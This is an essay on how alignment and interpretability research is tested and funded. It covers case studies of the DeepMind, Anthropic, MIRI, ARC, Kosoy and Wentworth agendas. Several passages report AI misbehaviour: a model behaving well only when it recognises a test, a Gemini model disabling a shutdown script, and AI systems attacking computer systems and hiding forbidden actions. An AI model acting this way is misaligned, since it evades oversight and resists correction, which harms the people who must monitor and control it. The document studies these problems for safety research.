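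Researchers can sometimes create the problem themselves. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and other researchers tried to find it. Because the first group knew the goal, the exercise could give a clear result even though it tested something as vague as understanding a model.

Other problems have no good test case yet. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Google DeepMind considers it extremely important to be able to detect deception in such models, but it thinks researchers should usually leave problems like this until better test cases exist, because nobody knows what the models will look like. Theoretical agendas often have no model to test.

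### Why success on current models can mislead

Alignment researchers mostly want to make future models safe, so a test on a current model is only a proxy for what they care about. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

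A proxy can also stop working when models change. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then weakened the internal activity associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Weakening that activity might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Google DeepMind doubts this.

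Reading a model's written reasoning is another method that works well now but may not keep working. Google DeepMind used it to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and once the researchers clarified this, it always complied. But newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

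A quick test is therefore better at showing which methods to drop than which to rely on. Suppose 20% of new methods would work on future models, and that 90% of those pass a test on current models, as do 40% of the rest. A method that passes then has a 36% chance of working later (0.18 / 0.50), and one that fails has a 4% chance (0.02 / 0.50).

The case for stopping after a failure depends on the assumption that 90% of the methods that would work later could pass today. If only 40% could, the chance that a method would work later would be 20% whether it passed or failed, and the funder would learn nothing from the result. Much of the disagreement about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

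### Steinhardt's rule for failing fast

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, argues that researchers tend to work in the wrong order. They begin with the parts of a project they know how to do, then reach the hard part, discover that it can't work and have to throw the rest away. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, made little progress for over a year before he changed his approach. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, although he says other changes also helped.

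His rule is to start with the part that is likeliest to reveal a fatal problem per unit of time. If a part takes *T* days and succeeds with probability *p*, and a fatal problem is as likely to appear on one day as on the next, then

failure rate = ln(1 / *p*) / *T*

and the parts with the highest rates should come first.

Suppose a coding model sometimes writes that it has tested its code when it has not, and a team wants to detect these false statements from the model's internal activity. The project has three parts, and all of them have to succeed.

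| Part | Time | Chance of success | Failure rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 2,000 transcripts | 20 days | 90% | 0.005 |
| Show that the false claims are lies and not honest mistakes | 2 days | 50% | 0.35 |
| Beat a second model that simply reads the transcripts | 5 days | 40% | 0.18 |

The obvious order is to label the transcripts first. If the team discovers a failure only at the end of each part, it will spend an average of 24 days before it finishes or gives up:

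20 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.45 × 5 ≈ 24

Following Steinhardt's rule, it would check for honest mistakes first, then try to beat the second model, and label the transcripts last:

2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.5

The project succeeds 18% of the time in either order. A team that works through similar ideas until one succeeds would therefore need about 134 days in the obvious order and 47 in the better one.

The team needs some transcripts to do the other two parts. Steinhardt's solution is to run a quick test of every part before doing any of them in full. Here, the team could label 100 transcripts in a day and use those for the two risky parts, which adds a day to each attempt and brings the total to about 53 days per success.

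A trial on a hundred transcripts might be too small to show that a good detector works. But even if it wrongly rejected 30% of the detectors that would have beaten the second model, the team would need only about 66 days per success, half as long as in the obvious order. Rejecting a good detector does little harm here because the team has other ideas that are just as good. It would do much more harm if a funder had only one promising approach to an important problem.

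Steinhardt also warns against giving up on an approach because one attempt failed. A single experiment might test only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so he wants researchers to find out why it failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason, rather than rule the idea out because they feel discouraged. His method can apply to theory too, since a counterexample can quickly show that a planned proof will not work. But the method requires a way to expose a fatal flaw with little effort, and many long agendas lack one.

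### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for one concept a person could recognise, such as danger or a question mark.

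The team could not check the dictionary directly because nobody knew which concepts a language model used. It measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the activations and how few entries it needed. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, reported a design that improved the trade-off between accuracy and the number of entries. The team later concluded that it had learned little from these scores, because it could not tell how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful.

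Later evidence supports this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a more practical test. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to make models understandable. They tested this on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a detector based on a few dictionary entries to ignore accidental patterns in the training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

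The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. Smith and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, some disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. The probe scored over 0.99 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector based on a single dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 entries fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

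The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a difference that a detector could have used as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues removed such differences from the data, which probably improved the probe's results too.

The team described the results as disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Other groups had also found that sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found several uses that looked promising at first, but simple baselines did about as well. Autoencoders also had known technical flaws, and their few clear successes were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks. The team therefore gave them lower priority without abandoning them. It said it might return to them if someone made significant progress on the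 flaws or found an especially important and tractable direction.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the test was a poor one because even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. A detector that uses fewer concepts does not necessarily work better on new data. Linear probes need labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues had thousands. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when researchers can't collect such examples of the behaviour they want to detect. It may be very hard, for instance, to find examples that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes.

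Smith and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since they became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. Neel Nanda, another member of the team, replied to Marks that the team had based its decision on all the evidence together, and that it should have been easier to find uses for really good autoencoders. Marks agrees that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already. He objected more to the choice of task than to testing early.

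### Two weeks to find something

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had turned this experience into a general policy it calls pragmatic interpretability. The policy is that researchers should pick a problem that matters for safety, find a task on a current model that tracks progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first. A simple method had worked well in the Sonnet 4.5 case, where Anthropic's researchers found the pattern they needed by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

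Researchers who are following their curiosity should set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, or longer if the experiments are slow, after which researchers should drop a direction that has shown no promise. They can extend the limit, but preferably only once.

This is a very short review horizon for a project, but it is much more forgiving for the researcher, who keeps a job and can try a different approach to the same problem. Manso's argument that people avoid exploring when failure threatens their future therefore applies less here than it would to someone living from grant to grant.

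The policy could still stop good work. One of Lindsey's projects began with a vague question about the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of activity in the model that seemed to correspond to this character. Only then could they set a measurable task, such as checking whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before they found the pattern.

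Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's team can work within looser limits because it has good judgement and early access to new models, in which there is a lot to discover. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that their own approach might miss some breakthroughs, and they disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be. They want some of the field to continue doing it, but think too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

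### Anthropic's shift in priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long had the ambitious goal of breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying, at a less detailed level, how models think.

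The reasons were partly practical. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking", and the models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

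One of the team's newer tools is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. It estimates how small changes in the activations at that point would affect the words the model produces later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that filters out misleading signals. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. Researchers can run this kind of test quickly by giving a model problems whose intermediate steps they already know.

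The two teams changed course for different reasons. Google DeepMind did so mostly because its results were disappointing, which is evidence against the method. Anthropic did so partly because other work had become more urgent. That can be a good reason to move researchers, but it is not evidence that the old agenda would have failed. When a leading team leaves a field, funders should find out why before cutting support for everyone else.

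### Did the teams change course too early?

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Methods that only seem to work on current models may break without warning on very different ones.

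Gao also argues that ambitious work can get feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of what each part of a model does, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also switch off everything except the parts that supposedly produce a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. No existing method passes the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers measure progress on weaker ones.

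The field has made progress by those weaker standards. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

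*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers more recent support. Many researchers had turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. The paper found that neurons are active only sparsely and that short descriptions can predict when they respond. If this holds widely, the failure of sparse autoencoders was partly specific to that method, and researchers may have a simpler way to understand models.

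Others object to the pragmatic approach in principle. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in reply to Google DeepMind that nobody can predict the practical value of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that once a field rewards results on practical tasks, the surviving methods will be those that beat simple baselines, whether or not they improve understanding. It adds that tools for translating a model's activity into text can describe thoughts the model never had.

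These are good reasons to keep some ambitious work going, but they do not show that it will succeed. One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is impossible, because a capable model contains too much detail about the world for any person to grasp. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

### What result would show who was right?

How well Gao's approach scales would be an early sign of whether it can succeed. His next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, which he expects would make GPT-2 easier to explain. The largest GPT-2 is about 13 times the size of GPT-1. If explaining it took only two or three times as much work as explaining GPT-1, complete understanding of much larger models would start to look feasible. If it took 13 times as much or more, Google DeepMind's doubts would look justified, unless AI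 systems could do most of the work.

The main disagreement is about which methods will keep working on later models, and researchers could test that directly. Each side would choose its methods now and apply them unchanged two years later to new models in which other researchers had planted hidden goals. The investigators should not see the training data, because Marks and his colleagues found that searching the data worked well in the exercise that Google DeepMind described. The shift away from methods based on deeper understanding would look premature if those methods found goals that were missed using probes and the models' written reasoning, but the teams would have been right to change course if the simpler methods did just as well.

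This comparison requires someone to continue the ambitious work in the meantime. If every team had followed Google DeepMind, the lack of later successes would prove nothing, because nobody would have been trying. For now, the work still attracts interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, one of Tigges's co-authors.

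## What have long-running theoretical alignment programs produced?

The four best-known theoretical programs in alignment have produced new mathematics, and other theorists use some of it, but no program has reported that a deployed AI system relies on its main results. The largest, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ended in 2024 after its leaders concluded that alignment research was moving too slowly. The other three continue under the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and two researchers with small teams, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth.

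| Program | Started | Size | Best-known result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | 2013 | $1.65 million in 2015, $5.4–7.7 million a year in 2019–2023 (all of MIRI's work) | Logical induction | Team closed in 2024 |
| ARC's theory work | 2021 | A small research team | Predicting a random network's average output without sampling | Growing under a returning leader |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 2018 | Two researchers, seeking a third | Infra-Bayesianism | Continuing |
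| Wentworth's natural abstractions | 2021 | Between one and ten people, counting everyone in the field | Natural latents | Continuing |

MIRI's case is the most useful to a funder because Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, reviewed the research in its third year and published its reasoning.

### Putting probabilities on unproved mathematics

MIRI started in 2000 under another name and took up full-time technical research in 2013. Under its agent foundations agenda, MIRI studied how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, hoping the answers would help people build trustworthy advanced AI.

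Part of the agenda concerned a gap in probability theory. The standard theory assumes that a reasoner instantly sees every logical consequence of what it knows, so it should assign probability 1 to any statement it could prove. Nobody can do this, but people can still sensibly say that the trillionth digit of pi has a 50% chance of being even.

In 2016 MIRI announced logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary betting market. When a statement has a probability of 20%, a ticket that pays $1 if it is true costs 20 cents. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns the prices don't reflect, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

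Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the market keeps pricing such tickets at 20 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a program that sold every such ticket would make an average of 10 cents on each, and its winnings would grow without limit. The algorithm therefore has to lower the price towards 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a machine could in principle hold sensible beliefs about mathematics it has not had time to work out.

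### The review in year three

In 2016, MIRI gave Open Philanthropy five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Steinhardt, and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

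Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, although one paper was a clear exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so this objection looks stronger now.

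Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, and warned that it would probably not renew its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It still gave some money partly because it did not trust its own judgment of the research. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, Paul Christiano, was the most optimistic about it.

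The outside academics never saw logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive result. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed it from a presentation.

MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time for discussion. If that was true, Open Philanthropy could learn almost nothing about MIRI's progress from the poor reviews. But a funder can't accept this defence from everyone, since any program with poor reviews could use it.

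### One enthusiastic reviewer

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains that the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance.

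A single enthusiastic review is weak evidence when a funder has asked many people. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of loving worthless work. Thirteen reviewers, the number Open Philanthropy had consulted by then, would produce at least one such review about half the time (1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%). In Open Philanthropy's favour, the new reviewer had read a finished paper that the earlier academics had not seen. Open Philanthropy was also looking for a small chance of great value, so one expert who sees that chance may matter more than several who do not.

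In February 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years on a committee's recommendation, bringing the total for its three grants to about $6.9 million.

### Why MIRI stopped

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions that involved more engineering. It hoped to find a way of building AI that people could understand and align, without using the training methods behind today's neural networks. MIRI kept most of this work secret, so outsiders could not judge it. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed".

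Soares did not know whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought the work was too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive, and that it would be better to give up and look for something with a real chance of success. Some colleagues still had hope for the theory and tried to rescue it.

MIRI still had money when it abandoned the project. Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year, and MIRI decided not to hold its winter fundraiser. This case is a counterexample to the fear that researchers with secure funding will never abandon a failing project, although MIRI took nearly four years to do so.

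A smaller agent foundations team continued until 2024. By then MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI made this change because its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and politicians and the public had been surprisingly willing to listen to warnings about extinction. One colleague added a dissent, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research, including research that could help regulators write safety standards.

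MIRI (2024) reports spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or roughly $29–36 million in total. It concluded that its own alignment research and everyone else's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Because MIRI was pessimistic about the whole field, its decision to stop agent foundations research is poor evidence that this work was less promising than other kinds of alignment research.

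The closure was abrupt for at least one researcher. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) described being out of work for over a month without new funding. The decision process and the search for grants and jobs had already taken much of the research time in the first half of the year. An HHMI investigator who fails a review gets two years to make the same transition. Demski found money to continue and, according to *Understanding Trust project update*, ran a project in 2025 with four mentees, two of whom co-authored a paper.

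### How people judge MIRI's record

MIRI failed by its own standard of preventing a catastrophe. Its supporters argue that the agenda was reasonable when almost nobody else was working on the problem. One employee, speaking personally in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the agent foundations team an obviously good bet at the time.

Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with work that a review of its papers would miss. MIRI had been writing about how to give an AI the right values since 2001, and it had inspired or helped other researchers who went on to do useful work. MIRI also influenced the field's vocabulary. "Deceptive alignment", now a standard term for a model that behaves well only to avoid correction, comes from a 2019 paper co-written by Scott Garrabrant, who also led the work on logical induction.

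This influence is real but hard to value. Other people might have raised the same problems a few years later, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's manner had sometimes made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of those problems.

### ARC and the tampered camera

ARC's early theory work was about eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a model that predicts security-camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might predict footage in which everything looks fine, even though it has worked out that the footage is false.

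Training the model to answer questions about the bank does not solve this. People can check its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports the truth and one that reports what people would believe give the same answers, so they get the same score. The visitor who wrote the account found the problem philosophically sensible but had trouble thinking of experiments to run on existing models.

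ARC hoped to solve it with heuristic arguments, which explain why a computation behaves as it does but don't offer the certainty of a proof. With such an explanation of why the footage normally shows a safe vault, researchers might notice when the vault looked safe for a different reason, such as a tampered camera.

This has not worked so far. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Work on the idea is mostly on hold while ARC works on the explanations themselves.

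### A yardstick after four years

Until 2025, ARC had no particular standard for deciding whether its explanations were good enough, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges. It then adopted one. An explanation of a network should let researchers estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as they could by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. If they could afford *N* random runs, the estimate has to satisfy, on average,

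squared error ≤ variance of the output / *N*

Suppose a network outputs yes 49% of the time and a rough calculation gives 50%. With 10,000 random runs, the typical sampling error is half a percentage point, just small enough to detect the difference. ARC's method has to match that accuracy by identifying why the network outputs yes less often than the rough calculation predicts.

The practical goal is to estimate the chance of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so researchers would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see it once. If they knew how the model worked, they could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. This would also help with a model that behaves well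 whenever anyone tests it, because researchers would not have to assume that it behaves similarly when untested.

ARC has met its standard for networks with random weights and for several simpler mathematical problems. Trained networks are much harder because training creates structure that the estimate must account for. By late 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on a network with two layers of weights in which training changed only the second. In its 2026 account, ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding and describing such structure, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

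ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, so outsiders can now test part of its work. They can compete on accuracy without accepting ARC's broader theory, which was never possible with the original problem of latent knowledge.

### Disagreement inside ARC

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) objects that some facts about a model have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack" simply because it does. If ARC accepts such facts without explanation, it needs a principle that stops it from also accepting "the model always behaves nicely when asked", because that behaviour could conceal deception.

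Matolcsi had held similar doubts from the beginning. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders needed only minutes to reach questions he could not answer. He stayed for 15 months, partly because he hoped to settle the argument and partly because he feared he would find nothing else to do. Leaders at ARC always had answers that sounded convincing, but he could never reproduce them afterwards. A colleague replied that the objections concerned finer details, and that only someone who examined those details could tell whether the objections were fatal.

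Matolcsi also regards ARC's 2025 paper on estimating rare outputs as a negative result, because the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He adds that these were only first experiments.

Christiano, who founded ARC, returned to lead it in August 2026 and answered some of the criticism. ARC previously expected to leave some purely logical facts unexplained, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now aims to explain every purely computational fact about a system, and to treat facts as given only when they come from data about the outside world. The new goal is more ambitious, but Christiano thinks it also means ARC will succeed or fail sooner.

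In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks there is less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. He still considers the work worthwhile because existing alignment methods might fail on much more capable systems, and ARC could provide a backup. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

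ARC's best-known practical work came from its evaluations group, which tested what AI models could do on their own and became a separate organisation, METR. As Matolcsi points out, this group and ARC's theory group worked on completely different things, so METR's success is no evidence for the theory.

### Kosoy's incomplete theories of the world

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers prove an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. One obstacle is that ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of complete theories of the world and gradually shifts belief towards the better ones. Many of its guarantees fail if the true theory is not on the list, which is normally the case because the real world is too complicated for any machine inside it to have a complete theory.

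Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and introduced in 2020, lets an agent use incomplete theories. Suppose a machine prints a string of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent can find. The agent can hold the theory that every second digit is 0, leave the others open, and plan for the worst case on those. Offered either a guaranteed $4 or $10 if one of the unpredictable digits is a 1, it takes the $4, but it would still bet confidently on the digits it can predict.

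Kosoy's *New Paper* (2025) describes a more recent result with Appel about regret, which is how much worse an agent does than it would have done with the best available strategy. Mainstream researchers already had a general theory of how small regret can be. Appel and Kosoy extended it to incomplete theories, with slightly looser limits on regret. Their algorithm forms beliefs in much the same way as logical induction, so MIRI's result was useful to other theorists nine years later. However, MIRI had also supported Kosoy's work, so the idea had not spread far beyond MIRI.

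This agenda gets more conventional academic scrutiny than the others. According to Kosoy's profile, the alignment work is also the subject of a PhD at the Technion, an Israeli university. Mathematicians can check the theorems without deciding whether the results will make AI safer. Kosoy's draft was one of those that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, and it received very mixed reviews. A revised version, with Appel as co-author, appeared in a logic journal by 2020.

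Few people can follow the work well enough to judge how useful it will be. In 2022 Kosoy's collaborators advertised a job for someone to help explain it, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* now introduces the basics to newcomers. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal on the funding website Manifund, but raised nothing. That may only mean that donors there could not evaluate the proposal, but small donors are unlikely to replace a specialist funder for research like this.

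### Wentworth's search for shared concepts

Wentworth wants to know whether different minds, including artificial ones, tend to arrive at the same concepts. If an AI system has much the same concept of honesty as people, researchers might be able to find that concept inside the system and direct the system towards it. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023) proposes first clearing up the theory of agency and abstraction, then using it to build interpretability tools that keep working on new systems, and finally looking inside an AI for a suitable target.

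His main result concerns what he and David Lorell call natural latents. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. The bias is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Once an observer knows the bias, earlier flips do not help to predict later ones:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | bias) = *P*(*x*₁ | bias) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | bias)

Observers can also learn the bias from different parts of the data. If two people each watched a different set of 500 flips, their estimates would usually differ by no more than about six percentage points.

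Wentworth and Lorell proved that when a concept meets both conditions, any other concept that fully accounts for the connections between the flips must contain the same information. A second observer could use different words or a more complicated model, but that description would still include the coin's bias. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true, which matters because real concepts rarely meet them exactly.

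Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists related work by others, including Garrabrant and Demski from MIRI. It also lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by four machine learning researchers, which argues that different AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. The paper supports the general idea that minds converge on shared concepts, but it does not apply Wentworth's theorem, and models could agree about what a cat is without sharing people's concept of honesty.

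Wentworth publicly reviews his plan around the end of each year. In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, he says it has not changed much over the past few years. Theoretical work can take that long, so a stable plan is not a bad sign in itself. But it means a funder could learn little from the annual updates unless Wentworth said in advance what result would make him change course.

### What four cases can test

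We cannot tell from these cases whether patient funding works for alignment theory. They are well known partly because they lasted, and similar agendas that ended after a year or two have mostly been forgotten. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved with shorter grants or on other problems. People also disagree about what counts as success. Logical induction, for example, succeeded as mathematics, but MIRI's leaders were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

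Even if all four programs failed completely, that would prove little. If each had a 10% chance of a major success, the figure Christiano gives for ARC, all four would still fail 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Their failure would raise the odds that such programs are worthless, rather than that each has a 10% chance of success, by a factor of only about 1.5. A funder would need 29 programs like these to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

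The cases are more useful for testing general claims about how research ends and how funders judge it. MIRI shows that researchers sometimes stop voluntarily even when they have money, and Matolcsi's account shows that a person can also stay for many months without believing in the work. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support within about a year while its advisers remained sceptical, which shows that even careful expert review may not settle a funding decision.

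### Would a review in year three or year seven have decided differently?

The table shows what a reviewer would have found at each point, counting from the start dates above.

| | Year three | Year seven |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016: logical induction not yet written up, other papers mostly unimpressive | 2020: leaders say the newer research has largely failed |
| ARC | 2024: no standard for measuring progress, at least one researcher sceptical | 2028 |
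| Kosoy | 2021: infra-Bayesianism recently introduced | 2025: new theorem on regret |
| Wentworth | 2024: natural latents | 2028 |

A strict reviewer would probably have stopped MIRI and ARC in year three. Kosoy and Wentworth would have had a better chance of continuing, because each had a recent mathematical result. These decisions would have depended more on when results happened to appear than on which agenda was most likely to make AI safe.

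Stopping MIRI in 2016 would have saved tens of millions of dollars. The field would still have had the idea of logical induction, which MIRI's researchers already had, although they might have taken longer to publish it. Most of the later money went to work that MIRI's leaders judged a failure, but a reviewer in 2016 could not have foreseen this because that work did not begin until 2017. Ending the agent foundations work would have avoided it only by accident, and might also have prevented MIRI's later support for Kosoy.

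In year seven, a reviewer of MIRI would have had little left to decide, because Soares had already announced that the main research had failed, and he had seen the secret work that outsiders could not see. A funder would have learned more by asking MIRI's researchers what they now believed than by commissioning another set of reviews.

ARC is the best example of progress that an early review could have prevented. By 2024 it had spent about three years on a problem that was hard to turn into experiments, and one of its own mathematicians thought the agenda was unsound. A year later it had a measurable goal and was making its fastest progress since at least 2022. Whether that progress was worth waiting for depends on how the approach performs on trained networks. If Christiano's estimate is right, ARC may know by August 2027 that its approach has failed, which would be too late for a review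 in year three but about a year before one in year seven.

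## Do short AI timelines weaken the case for patient funding?

Short timelines weaken the case for patient funding if people have to finish the research. A radical approach is valuable because it improves later work, so it needs time after the first results. But some forecasters now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers within about a year. The case is stronger if AI also speeds up alignment research or can complete agendas that people have only begun. AI can already solve many hard problems whose answers are easy to check, but there is much less evidence that it can tell a good theory of alignment from a bad one.

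### How long does a radical approach need?

Manso's two-period model leaves only one period in which to use a discovery. Suppose instead that there are several. A known approach succeeds with probability 0.5 in each period. A radical one starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.8 after a success, and researchers go back to the known approach after a failure. If *m* periods remain after the first, trying the radical approach once gives an expected number of successes of

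0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8*m* + 0.7 × 0.5*m* = 0.3 + 0.59*m*

The known approach yields 0.5 + 0.5*m* expected successes, where *m* is the number of periods after the first. Exploring produces 0.2 fewer expected successes in the first period but 0.09 more in each later one, so it breaks even after about 2.2 later periods (0.2 / 0.09). With two later periods, exploring yields 1.48 successes and the known approach yields 1.50. With three, the totals are 2.07 and 2.00.

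The radical approach thus needs four periods. If each lasts two years, work that starts now would take eight years and finish at the end of 2034. If AI makes research four times faster, the work would take two years and finish at the end of 2028. Funders could then review the work sooner, but they would need just as much tolerance for failure, because the first attempt would still fail 70% of the time.

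AI has to speed up both approaches for this to work. If it made only the known approach four times faster, that approach would produce two successes every two years. The radical approach would produce only 0.8 successes in the same time, even after it had proved successful, so it would never be worth trying.

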